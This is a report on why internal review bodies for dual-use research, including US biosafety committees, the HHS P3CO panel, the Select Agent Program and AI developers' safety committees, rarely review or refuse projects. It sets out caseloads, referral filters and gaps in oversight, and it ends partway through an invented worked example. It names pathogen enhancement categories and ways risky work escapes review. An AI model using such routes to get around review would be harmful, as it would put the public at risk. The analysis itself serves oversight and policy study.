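# Why internal review bodies for dual-use research are rarely used: biosecurity committees and AI developers

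## What are these review bodies, and what counts as using one?

Dual-use research is research done for legitimate ends whose results could also help someone cause serious harm. Universities, funding agencies and companies that build AI systems have set up internal bodies to review such work before it starts, before it is funded or before its product is released to the public. In this process, called risk-benefit review, members weigh what the work might achieve against the chance of an accident or deliberate misuse, consider which precautions would lower that chance, and advise whether the work should go ahead and on what terms. Some of these bodies see almost no cases, and others meet often but seldom refuse anything. This could mean that they are missing dangerous work, or that very little research is dangerous enough to need them.

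The standard example from biology dates from 2012, when two studies described versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that researchers had modified until it spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble ours. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the benefits and risks of such work. The studies identified the kinds of mutation that might let H5N1 evolve in nature into a virus that passes easily from person to person, but a modified virus can escape from a laboratory, and someone can use a published method to do harm. GAO interviewed eight experts about gain-of-function research (research that gives pathogens new or stronger traits) that could make pathogens more dangerous to people. Seven said it had advanced scientific knowledge, and seven said it carried safety and security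 risks. They split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. None of the literature GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitively come from such research, though one of the eight experts was convinced that COVID-19 had. Reviewers therefore have to weigh benefits that experts dispute against harm that may not have happened yet.

In AI, one example is a model that is good at finding flaws in software. A hospital's engineers can use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems, but an intruder can use it to find the same flaws and break in. Here the product itself is dangerous, and the company that built it can release it to millions of people at once.

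### Who decides what

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) decides whether a laboratory can do proposed work safely. Any institution that takes money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for research with altered or laboratory-made genetic material must have one. At the federal health agencies' own laboratories, according to GAO, IBC members check whether the researcher has picked the right level of containment for the pathogen and whether the facilities, working practices and staff training match it. Some institutions also have their IBC review other hazardous biological work, and a draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the committees' remit to biohazards in general.

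An institutional review entity (IRE) instead decides whether a project is dual-use research of concern (DURC). US policy used that label for life-science research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, safety or national security. A project can pass its IBC review and still be DURC, because someone could misuse a published result without entering the laboratory. Under the 2014 policy, federally funded institutions needed an IRE if they worked with any of 15 listed agents and toxins. If the IRE found DURC, it drew up a plan with the investigator and the funder to reduce the risk. An institution could use its IBC as its IRE, although the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), in its guidance page *Implementation of the Institutional DURC Policy*, told institutions to consider the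 IRE's distinct responsibilities first. This overlap makes cases harder to count, because one group may do both jobs at the same meeting.

HHS had its own panel above the institutions, the P3CO Review Group (P3CO stands for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight"). It advised whether the department should fund research expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen (ePPP). Roughly, an ePPP is a pathogen that someone has made more transmissible or more virulent, and that is likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. The definition excluded pathogens found in nature, however dangerous, as well as surveillance and growing virus strains for vaccines. Other departments could have set up their own panels, but HHS seemed to be the only one that had when the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2022)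 appeared.

An AI developer's safety committee sometimes decides whether a model is safe enough to release and with what protections, but more often it advises an executive who decides. It works from the company's safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous abilities to required safeguards. The company writes that policy, appoints the committee and earns revenue from the release.

Readers who have worked in a university or hospital are probably more familiar with the ethics board for research on human subjects, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States. NIH counts IRBs, IBCs and animal-care committees as the three pillars of institutional oversight in biomedical research, but unlike the bodies described above, an IRB exists to protect the people who take part in a study. Under the Common Rule, the federal regulation on human-subjects research, boards should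 not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings when they assess its risks, and those effects include misuse by a stranger years later. Investigators know whether they are recruiting patients, so an IRB receives a steady flow of cases without anyone having to judge that a study is dangerous, whereas a dual-use body usually gets a case only after someone has made that judgement.

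### The US rules, 2012 to 2026

The US government issued its first DURC oversight policy in 2012 and a companion policy in 2014 for research institutions, which had to comply from September 2015. In October 2014 it also paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published guidance in January 2017 on how departments could review such work, and HHS ended its own pause that December by adopting the framework under which the P3CO panel operated. In May 2024 OSTP issued a single policy to unify the DURC and ePPP rules, and gave agencies a year to align their guidance with it. In May 2025, Executive Order 14292 directed OSTP to revise or replace that policy and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" (DGOF) research in the meantime. The replacement,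 *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20 and supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It bars federal money for DGOF research and sends "potential DGOF" proposals to a single independent third-party review body (ITPRB). The policy is not yet fully in effect, and NIH's notice of July 28, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), keeps potential DGOF projects on hold until NIH has set its own requirements.

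### One project and one model

Suppose a virologist at an American university applies to NIH in 2019 to study which mutations would let a strain of bird flu spread between mammals. The DURC policies and the HHS framework were both in force at the time.

She begins by checking whether her plan uses a listed agent and could produce one of the listed effects, such as greater transmissibility. She thinks it might, and tells the university's IRE. If she had missed the issue, the IRE might never have heard of the project. The IBC reviews containment. The IRE concludes that the work is DURC, and the university then has 30 days to notify the funder. She and the IRE write a risk mitigation plan, which might change the design of the experiments, add security measures or include tests of whether existing drugs still work against the altered virus. NIH officials told GAO that the agency would not fund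 a proposal that the local committee had not approved.

At NIH, outside scientists score the proposal for merit and comment on its hazards. If it scores well, it goes to a programme officer at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that handles most research of this type. The officer flags it as possible ePPP work and passes it to a committee inside the institute, which decides whether it needs department-level review. If it does, the virologist can go forward to the P3CO panel, modify or drop the experiments that require the review, or submit a new proposal.

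She goes forward. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) lists the eight criteria that the panel's members apply:

- Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
- The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
- The potential benefits to society justify the risks.
- No safer method would answer the question equally well.
- The investigator and the institution have shown that they can do the work safely and respond to accidents.
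- The researchers will communicate the results responsibly.
- The type of funding allows continuing oversight.
- The research is ethically justifiable.

The criterion about pandemics makes danger a condition of approval, presumably because nobody should run such a risk to study a virus that poses no natural threat.

The panel can find the work acceptable, acceptable with extra precautions, acceptable if certain experiments change, or unacceptable. Its finding is advisory. NIH makes the decision, writes any conditions into the grant, and reports the outcome to the panel and to OSTP. Under the July 2026 policy, the ITPRB takes over the panel's role and also makes recommendations to the funder rather than binding decisions.

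The path for an AI model is shorter and stays inside one company. Suppose a developer has trained a model, and its safety framework sets a capability threshold for cyberattacks, a level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Staff test whether the model can break into a practice network unaided. It succeeds more often than its predecessor did, and the testers write up how close it comes to the threshold. The safety committee reads the results and a description of the planned protections, such as filters that block suspicious requests and a limit on who gets access. The committee can recommend release, release with more protections, or delay, and a senior executive then decides. Meanwhile, the company's engineers may already be using the model in their daily work. This is called internal deployment, and the company's framework determines whether it needs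 its own review.

The virologist's project could drop out, or become something milder, at half a dozen points before it reached the P3CO panel. The AI committee doesn't have this problem if every major launch triggers a review, but it may not be able to say no to the people who appointed it, and it may never see research that doesn't lead to a launch.

### Three meanings of "rarely used"

People who say that a review body is rarely used may mean any of three things, and each calls for different evidence.

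A review body can have members and a procedure but receive no cases. The P3CO panel came close to this, with only four projects referred to it by July 2025. Members of such a body have hardly had to exercise judgement, so the explanation must lie in the definitions of what qualifies for review and in the people who decide whether to refer a project.

When a review body approves every proposal without changes, its members may be approving them without scrutiny, or applicants may have learned what the body wants and built it in beforehand. Finding out which is true requires comparing the original drafts with the approved versions, because a count of decisions would look the same either way.

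A body with **no refusals** alters projects, sometimes substantially, but never stops one. This pattern is the easiest to mistake for failure, because a committee that can always remove the dangerous experiment and keep the rest may have little need to refuse. But a committee may also never refuse because it lacks the power to, or because its members want to avoid conflict.

In the narrow sense, a review body is used when a project reaches it and its members decide something about the project. That leaves out everything people do to avoid a review. The virologist, for example, could drop the experiments that would send her to the panel. The Congressional Research Service could find no public data on how many projects, if any, investigators had withdrawn after referral. Verdicts can also mislead. The panel found its third project, on influenza, acceptable with additional precautions, which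 would count as an approval. But according to GAO, NIH then funded the proposal only in a revised form that used other methods and involved no ePPP research, so the experiments that had brought the project to the panel did not go ahead under that award.

### GAO's five elements of effective oversight

How often a review body is used is a poor measure of its quality. GAO uses five elements that do not depend on frequency of use. It developed them for fields where accidents are unlikely but could do great and widespread damage, and has applied them to nuclear safety, oil and gas, and high-containment laboratories.

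- **Ability to perform reviews:** the overseers can carry out reviews and know enough about the work to tell whether people are complying with the requirements.
- **Technical expertise:** they have enough qualified staff to make sound assessments of safety and security.
- **Independence:** they are structurally separate from those they oversee.
- **Transparency:** they give key information to the people most affected by their operations.
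- **Enforcement authority:** they have clear and sufficient power to make others comply.

Internal bodies are at a disadvantage on independence. A university appoints its own IBC, and an AI company appoints its own safety committee, so neither is structurally separate in GAO's sense, however strong-minded its members are. Enforcement is also difficult for any body that can only advise.

None of the five concerns caseload, so a panel that received nothing all year could satisfy them all if no proposal met the definition that year. GAO complained in 2023 that HHS could not know whether its panel was missing proposals that met the definition. The panel could review only what a funding agency chose to refer, and HHS had never set a standard for when an agency should "reasonably anticipate" that a project would involve an ePPP.

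## How often have biosecurity review bodies been used?

The P3CO Review Group, HHS's panel for research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, has reviewed four projects since December 2017. HHS publishes a short account of each. NIH referred all four after its peer reviewers found them scientifically worthwhile.

| Referred | Subject | Panel's finding | What NIH did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 bird flu viruses come to spread through the air | Acceptable with changes | Funded it, with the changes as terms of the award |
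| 2018 | Transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | Acceptable with changes | Funded it on the same basis, until August 2020 |
| 2019 | Influenza research and surveillance centres, partly ePPP work | ePPP work not acceptable as proposed | Funded only the other work, until March 2021 |
| 2024 | Not public; mainly ePPP work | ePPP work not acceptable as proposed | Funded none of it |

The two projects of 2018 had been on hold since the pause of October 2014. NIH's reviewers had approved of both in 2013 and NIH had funded them, but during the pause the money went to other research within the same awards. In 2018 NIH sent both to the panel, with a risk-benefit analysis and a risk mitigation plan for each. The panel recommended changes to raise the benefits and lower the risks, and concluded that no safer method would answer the same questions equally well. NIAID released the money in 2019.

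The caseload is even smaller without that backlog. NIH referred two projects between the end of 2018 and May 2025, when Executive Order 14292 called for a halt to funding. The vague test for referral may be part of the reason. GAO recommended that HHS define the test, and in December 2025 it still listed that recommendation as not implemented.

The panel turned down the contested work in two of its four cases. These refusals suggest that it does not simply approve whatever it receives, but four cases are too few to give a meaningful refusal rate. One different decision would have changed the rate from 50 per cent to 25 or 75.

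Official accounts of the 2019 case also conflict. In one, the panel found the project acceptable with additional precautions. According to HHS's page, the panel found the ePPP components "not acceptable for HHS funding as proposed". GAO's 2026 audit groups the project with the two from 2018 as having become acceptable after changes or the removal of some elements, and counts only the 2024 proposal as unfunded. The total is therefore one or two refusals depending on the account, but two is the better count because the accounts agree that NIH did not fund the ePPP work.

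The 2024 proposal is the only one that got no money, and outsiders know the least about it. Anyone can look up the three funded projects in NIH's public grants database. HHS does not release the 2024 proposal because NIH never funded it, and does not explain in its summary which of the panel's eight criteria the work failed to meet, so future applicants can learn very little from the panel's most complete refusal.

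### Four cases out of how many?

Whether four is a low number depends on how many projects might have needed the panel's attention. The closest figure comes from NIH officials, who told GAO that from December 2017 to June 2024 the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents and toxins listed in the DURC policies.

NIH officials warned GAO that the yearly figures are not cumulative, because projects run for several years and NIH counts them again each year. Multiplying one year's figure by six or seven years gives well over a thousand projects, but it counts many of them more than once, so the total is too high to compare with the four cases. If every project lasted five years, for instance, 250 projects in any one year would include only about 50 new ones.

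A worse problem is that NIH's figure does not match the P3CO panel's remit. The figure counts work on listed agents, and most of that work may pose no dual-use concern. It could include a study of how to diagnose a listed disease, for example. The panel's remit does not depend on that list. HHS agencies file a separate inventory for low-pathogenic H7N9 flu, so NIH's 200 to 300 projects might not include one like the first in the table.

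Better figures exist inside the government. The 2012 DURC policy requires HHS's funding agencies to report regularly to the president's homeland security adviser on the research they support. They have to give three counts, each narrower than the last:

- projects that use one or more of the 15 listed agents and toxins;
- projects that could reasonably be expected to produce one or more of seven listed effects;
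- projects that meet the full definition of DURC.

They also summarise the risks of the DURC projects and the precautions against them. NIH's figure of 200 to 300 corresponds roughly to the first count. Outsiders could use the third to see how often a review of this work ends in a finding of DURC. GAO had access to the December 2024 inventory, but its report does not give that number, and HHS has not published it.

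Two other HHS agencies gave GAO figures of zero, for different reasons. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that the agency had never denied funding or approval to a pathogen project because of the risks of the research. However, FDA's biosafety committee can ask a researcher to address a concern and resubmit, and officials said that the committees withhold approval until researchers have addressed every concern. A project can therefore change substantially or stall indefinitely without anyone recording a denial.

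Officials at FDA and the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) said that as of December 2024 neither agency had funded any DURC or ePPP research. ASPR pays for the development of vaccines and treatments and coordinates the P3CO panel. In its guidance, ASPR tells reviewers to reject any proposal that involves gain-of-function research, so such a proposal would fail before anyone weighed its benefits against its risks.

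These figures cannot be added together or divided by one another because each agency reported something different. NIH counted the projects it supported on certain pathogens, FDA counted denials, and ASPR reported on a category that it refuses to fund. All the figures also rely on what officials told GAO. GAO examined the agencies' written procedures but did not check whether staff followed them, and it left out awards that grant recipients pass on to other institutions.

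Decisions by university committees are even harder to count. GAO doesn't report how many projects local IREs have examined, judged to be DURC or turned down. NIH's numbers cover only work that NIH supported, so they would omit any project that a university's IRE rejected or persuaded the researcher to drop. Since June 2025, NIH has required institutions to post the minutes of their IBC meetings, which should eventually let outsiders count some local decisions. But the requirement applies to IBCs, and a university's IRE may be a separate committee.

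Some of the missing totals would be easy to release. ASPR and CDC officials told GAO they supported giving the public more general information about their risk reviews. They thought agencies could share, for example, the number of pathogen projects reviewed and the number refused because of risk. CDC officials wanted agencies to consider security and proprietary information first. FDA officials said they did not publish such figures because nothing required them to. GAO recommended publication, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed.

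### Restricted experiments: review required by law

The Federal Select Agent Program, run jointly by CDC and the Department of Agriculture, is an outside regulator with legal authority, unlike the committees that universities and funders appoint for themselves. It regulates every laboratory in the United States that holds certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, whoever funds the work. A laboratory must get the programme's permission before starting an experiment that the regulations class as restricted, and the programme publishes its decisions every year.

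The regulations define three kinds of restricted experiment. The first would give a select agent resistance to a drug when that could make the disease harder to control. The second involves the genetic material for making the most lethal listed toxins, currently only botulinum toxin. The third, added in 2021, combines the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19.

In 2023, the Federal Select Agent Program received two requests that met the definition and denied both. In 2024, it again received two and approved both. All four were for laboratory-made versions of botulinum toxin, and the annual reports do not explain why the decisions differed.

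A longer series comes from Smith, Gangadharan and colleagues, in *Review of Restricted Experiment Requests, Division of Select Agents and Toxins* (2023). They work at the CDC division that handles the requests, so this is a regulator's account of its own work. Between 2014 and 2021 the division reviewed 113 requests:

- In 93 cases it decided that the experiment was not restricted, so the laboratory did not need the special permission.
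- It approved 12 restricted experiments. Eleven concerned botulinum toxin, and one would characterise drug-resistant monkeypox samples.
- It denied 8, all of which would have introduced drug resistance that could compromise control of a disease.

The division refused eight of the twenty restricted experiments it ruled on, or 40 per cent. It judged that the knowledge to be gained from those eight did not justify the danger to the public from an accidental release, even under the strictest safety and security conditions. It set conditions on the twelve it approved, such as a required level of containment, and in some cases the laboratory had to destroy the strains at the end of the study. An approval applies only to the institution and lead scientist who asked for it.

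Before deciding, the division asks for a description of the experiment, the containment, the biological material and any alternative that would avoid creating resistance to an important drug. The division's director makes the decision, with advice from a committee of government experts if the request raises something new. If the committee has dealt with the same question before, the director can follow precedent. Smith and colleagues left out incomplete and withdrawn requests, so their figures, like the P3CO record, don't show how many laboratories backed out when the questions became difficult.

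Although the programme has legal force, it receives very few submissions for restricted experiments. It received twenty in eight years, or two and a half a year on average, and all of them came from nine institutions, out of an average of 276 registered with the division. In 2024 the programme oversaw 230 registered institutions and carried out 196 inspections. It also approved 126 amendments that added a new research objective to a laboratory's registration and 551 that modified an existing objective or its attachments. Many of those modifications may have been minor, but they show how small a part of the regulated work falls under the special rule. This is a better comparison than NIH's 200 to 300 projects allow, because the same regulator handles both the ordinary changes and the restricted experiments.

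Laboratories made 93 requests about experiments that turned out not to need permission, more than four times as many as they made about experiments that did. CDC encourages such requests, and Smith and colleagues advise laboratories to ask when in doubt, partly to avoid later action against them for breaking the rules. The P3CO panel's public record has no similar group of doubtful cases that the panel sent back as outside its remit.

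Requests fell sharply, with yearly totals ranging from 54 down to 1. Approved restricted experiments also fell, to 12 from 31 in the division's previous study, which covered 2006 to 2013. Smith and colleagues suggest that laboratories now propose fewer restricted experiments, and that they learned what the definition covers and stopped sending experiments that fell outside it. The researchers also report no violations of the restricted-experiment rules between 2014 and 2021, compared with four that CDC referred for investigation in the earlier period, which resulted in fines. They interpret this as better compliance. That is plausible because these laboratories are inspected regularly, but inspectors could miss an experiment that a laboratory neither declared nor recorded.

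### The 2025 suspension

In 2025 NIH stopped a group of projects before deciding which were dangerous. An executive order of May 5 covered dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, and in a notice of June 18 NIH (2025) said it would end support for DGOF projects by foreign organisations in "countries of concern" or in countries without adequate oversight. It would suspend support for all other projects that met the order's definition.

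NIH also told the institutions it funds to search all their ongoing NIH-supported research for projects the agency had missed, using a definition that was less than two months old. The University of Maine passed the instruction on to its researchers, with a deadline of June 30, twelve days after the notice.

NIH's leadership asked NIAID to identify projects that could fall under the definition. NIAID staff did so, then assessed each project and shortened the list. In a statement that appears in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH called that assessment inappropriate and said its principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had ordered the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause. This departed far from ordinary review. NIAID had routinely made this sort of judgement under the P3CO framework, but now a project could lose its funding because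 it might fit the definition.

The suspension covered about 40 projects. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, put the total at more than 40 awards and counted at least 22 on tuberculosis, more than early press reports had found. It also described a letter to the White House, obtained by the journal *Science*, in which Memoli flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Those 172 should not be added to the total, because NIH had not necessarily stopped work on them.

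NIH halted 40 projects in 2025, while the P3CO panel had reviewed only four in its whole existence. The panel had therefore never reviewed at least 36 of the 40. The order covers much more than ePPP research, so these were not necessarily dangerous projects that the panel had missed. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news story from *Science*, points out that scientists do not usually expect tuberculosis to cause a dangerous outbreak, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Some of the other suspended projects studied the antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses, and did not work directly with pathogens.

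Tuberculosis research was probably affected because the new category depends on what an experiment might produce. The July 2026 policy largely keeps the executive order's wording, and Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* lists resistance to useful treatments among the outcomes that can make research on any biological agent count as DGOF. Research into why tuberculosis drugs stop working could easily come close to meeting that definition. Someone would have to read a project's proposal to decide whether it does, and the pause took effect before anyone had decided.

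The suspensions therefore cover projects that NIH stopped as a precaution because they might have met a broad definition. Their number is not a refusal rate or an estimate of how much dangerous research NIH was funding. The pause was called temporary, but according to Huxiu, the 40 projects were still suspended in September 2026, and NIH had by then halted at least several more.

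## How does a risky project reach review, and where does it drop out?

Before a project could reach HHS's P3CO panel, several people had to decide in turn that it might belong there. The investigator had to notice a possible problem, and the university's institutional review entity (IRE) had to agree. Staff at the funding agency then had to flag the proposal, and a committee at the agency had to refer it to the panel.

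This chain combined two sets of rules. The DURC policies of 2012 and 2014 applied to a fixed list of pathogens and toxins and gave duties to investigators, universities and funders. HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) had no such list and assigned duties only to the funding agency and HHS. It gave no formal role to an investigator who suspected that her own work would create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen (ePPP).

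| Rules | Who applied the test | What brought a project in |
|---|---|---|
| DURC policy of 2012 | Federal funding agencies | One of 15 agents or toxins, one of seven effects, and the definition of DURC |
| DURC policy of 2014 | Investigators and IREs | The same |
| HHS framework of 2017 | HHS funding agencies | Work "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an ePPP |

### The investigator and the university

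NIH slides reduce the DURC test to three questions. Does the research involve one of the 15 listed agents or toxins? Does it aim to produce one of seven listed effects? Does it meet the definition of DURC? A project needs the extra oversight only if the answer to all three is yes.

Both lists come from the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012). The agents include the viruses that cause Ebola, Marburg disease and smallpox, the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, botulinum toxin, the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus and highly pathogenic bird flu. Two of them, the foot-and-mouth and rinderpest viruses, mainly threaten livestock. An experiment has one of the seven effects if it would:

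- make the agent or toxin more harmful;
- disrupt immunity or a vaccine without a clinical or agricultural reason;
- make the agent resist useful drugs or other treatments, or help it escape detection;
- make it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
- change which species or tissues it can infect;
- make a population more susceptible to it;
- recreate a listed agent that has died out or been eradicated.

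Each question is harder than the last. An investigator knows whether she has a listed agent, because all 15 are also select agents and her laboratory generally has to register to hold them. The question about effects requires her to predict her results, because the policy covers work that is "reasonably anticipated" to produce one of the effects as well as work that aims to. The definition requires her to imagine how someone else could misuse her results and how much damage that could do, which training in virology may not have prepared her for.

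The easiest question to answer, whether the pathogen is on the list, can also exclude the most projects. If a scientist planned to make a coronavirus spread faster, the DURC review would end at once because the list includes no coronavirus. It would also end if she worked with one of the weakened strains that the government exempts.

OSTP asked the public in 2013 whether the scope was right, and its *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) summarises the replies. Of the 18 comments on expanding the scope, 11 favoured keeping or narrowing it and seven favoured expansion. Eight warned that a wider scope would harm research. But one institution, which already checked all its recombinant DNA work and all its work at the second-highest containment level, reported that a wider scope would add no burden. Another commenter suggested dropping the list and reviewing any research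 that could produce one of the seven effects. OSTP kept the short list, saying that many institutions had never done this kind of review, and promised to reconsider once they had experience.

So the list was partly a concession to beginners. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014) never claimed that everything outside the list was safe. It reminded universities that other research might also be DURC and left them free to review it, but no federal agency would oversee those voluntary reviews under the policy.

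When an investigator did raise a project, her university's IRE had to decide whether it was DURC. The argument for giving universities this job was that they know best what goes on in their own laboratories. An IRE could say no on several grounds, because the definition requires that someone be able to misapply the results "directly" and that the threat be "significant" with "broad potential consequences". If members thought an attacker would need years of further work to use a result, they could reasonably conclude that it was not DURC, though another IRE could disagree about the same proposal.

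The policy seems to have been written in the expectation that universities would resist the label. It states that the label should not count against a project and, in general, does not mean scientists should refrain from doing the work or publishing it.

### The funder's staff and committee

Funders were supposed to catch risky projects that universities missed. The 2012 policy required federal agencies to examine all their current and proposed life-science projects for DURC, including any progress reports, whether or not a university had raised a concern. Agencies also had to report to the White House how many current DURC projects they had found in initial proposals and how many only in progress reports. Those numbers would show how often people recognised a risk late, but they aren't public.

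Finding the risk late left the agency with less leverage. Before awarding a grant, it could write precautions into the terms or decline to fund the work. Once the work was under way, it would consider changing the terms, and if that was not possible or desirable, it would ask the institution to take precautions voluntarily. If no precaution was adequate, the agency could ask the researchers to leave details out of their publications, classify the research or end the funding.

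The 2017 framework applied only to proposals. A funding agency had to refer a project to the panel if it was considering funding the project, independent reviewers had found the project scientifically worthwhile, and the agency had decided that the work was reasonably anticipated to involve an ePPP. A dangerous proposal with poor science would therefore be rejected at NIH without entering the panel's record.

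NIAID referred every case known by September 2022. A programme officer there screened outside proposals, and an internal committee decided which to refer. OSTP's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017), the basis for such reviews, suggested placing oversight in offices that do not report to the head of the component proposing to fund the research, according to GAO's 2023 audit. The panel meets this condition because another part of HHS coordinates it, but the people who chose which proposals it would see worked for NIAID, which wanted to fund the research. GAO described these arrangements without objecting to them and focused on the test that NIAID's staff had to apply.

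### What does "reasonably anticipated" mean?

HHS never defined "reasonably anticipated", the phrase that decided whether a project went to the panel. One of the ten experts and organisations GAO consulted said that some people could take it to mean that an ePPP was more likely than not, and others that it was certain. An experiment with a 60 per cent chance of producing one would go to the panel only under the first reading. An experiment with a 10 per cent chance would not go under either, even though a 10 per cent chance of creating a virus that could start a pandemic surely warrants review.

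The definition of an ePPP adds more guesswork, because the altered pathogen must be "likely" both to spread uncontrollably and to cause serious illness or death. The programme officer has to estimate how likely an experiment is to produce a pathogen that is likely to do both, usually without any data from human infections.

Requiring both properties also leaves out a virus that spreads very easily but kills only a small share of the people it infects. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the government, wanted to close this gap. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* reports that the board's draft definition would have included any engineered virus that could overwhelm the health system. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group critical of this research, but its point about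 COVID-19, that a virus with a low death rate can kill millions if enough people catch it, is hard to dispute.

Descriptions of the framework also differ on which pathogen has to be dangerous. HHS's definition applies to the pathogen that results from the experiment, so the starting material could be harmless. But GAO paraphrases the framework as covering work that enhances pathogens already likely to cause wide and uncontrollable disease. On that narrower reading, a project that turned a harmless virus into a dangerous one might not qualify.

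HHS referred readers to a 2016 NSABB report for examples, but GAO found that the examples repeated the definition without making it more specific. HHS and CDC officials agreed that the wording was open to subjective judgement and that more clarity would help. NIH officials disagreed and called the criteria well defined. Yet NIAID had written its own guidance for staff, which suggests that some staff there found the criteria difficult to use. In that guidance, NIAID advised staff to err on the side of inclusion when identifying possible ePPP research.

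That advice counts against the suspicion that NIAID was simply keeping proposals from the panel, but it doesn't settle the matter. Staff who err on the side of inclusion still need to know what to include, and the institute's committee could remove proposals they had flagged. Mary Denigan-Macauley, who led the audit, told U.S. Right to Know that without a consistent definition "we don't have assurance that they're seeing all of them". The campaign group took the small number of referrals as a sign that NIH was holding back proposals. GAO's more limited finding was that HHS could not know whether it was missing any. GAO did not identify a proposal that NIH should have referred.

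In January 2023, GAO recommended that HHS set a standard for "reasonably anticipated", publish more about the panel's members and how they apply their criteria, and assess a problem with emergency exemptions from the select agent rules. HHS agreed with the recommendation on exemptions. It neither agreed nor disagreed with the other two, saying that it expected the NSABB's work to inform its next steps. According to GAO's 2026 audit, HHS had still not implemented either of those two in December 2025. By then, the executive order of May 2025 had suspended the research that the standard was meant to sort.

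### At the panel

Under the framework, the panel had to recommend against funding a project that got this far if it failed any one of the eight criteria, so a large expected benefit could not make up for, say, a laboratory with a poor safety record. HHS told the panel to take extra care with projects that could have any of seven effects, which were nearly identical to those in the DURC policy.

HHS and OSTP could also jointly remove a pathogen from the system. After consulting other departments, they could decide that new information about its risks or benefits had made the panel's review unnecessary. Future projects with that pathogen would no longer need referral.

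### Redesign before referral

Some projects dropped out because the applicants made them safer. An applicant whose proposal needed the panel's review could avoid it by changing or removing the risky work, or by submitting a new proposal. No P3CO case would then follow.

Suppose the virologist from the opening section wants to give a bird flu virus a new trait. A programme officer warns her that the experiment will probably have to go to the panel, so she plans instead to study naturally occurring strains, which the framework exempts, or to use a computer model. NIH funds the revised project. The public record shows another influenza grant, but not that the rules prevented a dangerous experiment.

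The panel's case count depends on when applicants revise their proposals. Its third case was the influenza project that went ahead without its ePPP work. If the applicants had dropped that work before NIAID referred the proposal, the panel would have had three cases by July 2025 instead of four, and the same research would have gone ahead.

Redesign is probably the best outcome when a safer method answers the question equally well, which is also one of the panel's criteria. But the panel was supposed to weigh benefits as well as risks, and an applicant who removes an experiment to save time may be giving up something valuable that no one else can replace. A researcher could also avoid review and still do the experiment, either by rewording the proposal or by paying for the work with money that doesn't come from HHS.

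These possibilities make a low caseload hard to interpret. The threat of review was working if most of the missing projects became safer, but not if most changed only on paper or never came to anyone's attention.

### Research outside the rules

No one had to overlook anything for some risky work to go unreviewed, because the policies did not apply to it. The source of the money was the largest gap, and each set of rules treated it differently:

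- **The HHS framework** covered only research that HHS was considering funding.
- **The DURC policies** covered work with the 15 listed agents at any US institution that received federal money for life-science research, even if a private donor paid for the project in question. An institution with no such federal money was exempt. A foreign institution came under the rules only if US money paid for its work on a listed agent.
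- **The Federal Select Agent Program** applied whoever paid, but only to select agents.

A company could therefore enhance an unlisted virus with its own money without telling any of these bodies. OSTP officials told GAO that they aimed the 2017 guidance at federally funded research because they understood the government paid for most ePPP work. But neither they nor National Security Council officials could say how much of that work was privately funded. In 2009 GAO had recommended putting a single body in charge of regular government-wide evaluations of high-containment laboratories, which could have helped to establish the amount. The White House disagreed, and by December 2025 nobody had carried out that recommendation either.

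In April 2021 an official at a research institution voluntarily told CDC about a plan to combine the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. CDC judged that the result could cause a public health emergency if it escaped, and added these combinations to the select agent list that November. U.S. Right to Know describes the laboratory as privately funded. If the official hadn't told CDC, the work might have gone ahead before CDC knew that its list didn't cover these combinations.

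CDC could have closed more of the gap by listing the COVID-19 virus itself. Officials told GAO that this would have slowed the pandemic response, because laboratories would have had to report each time they found the virus in a patient's sample, and only registered laboratories could have worked with it to develop treatments. CDC could have exempted laboratories from these requirements, but for no more than 60 days. As a result of the emergency, research on the virus had less oversight when many laboratories were starting to study it.

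The NSABB was also worried about the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* (2023) lists the board's draft recommendations, which included removing some of these exemptions, extending oversight to research without federal funding, and spelling out what investigators and institutions had to do. The board also wanted someone to watch for ePPPs throughout a project, not just when researchers applied for funding.

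### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how losses at each step add up. Suppose 100 projects actually meet the definition for department-level review. For simplicity, the investigator and her university count as one filter.

| Filter | Invented recognition rate | Projects that continue | Projects that drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator and university recognise the issue | 60% | 60 | 40 |
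| Funder's staff flag the project | 70% | 42 | 18 |
| Funder's committee refers it | 50% | 21 | 21 |

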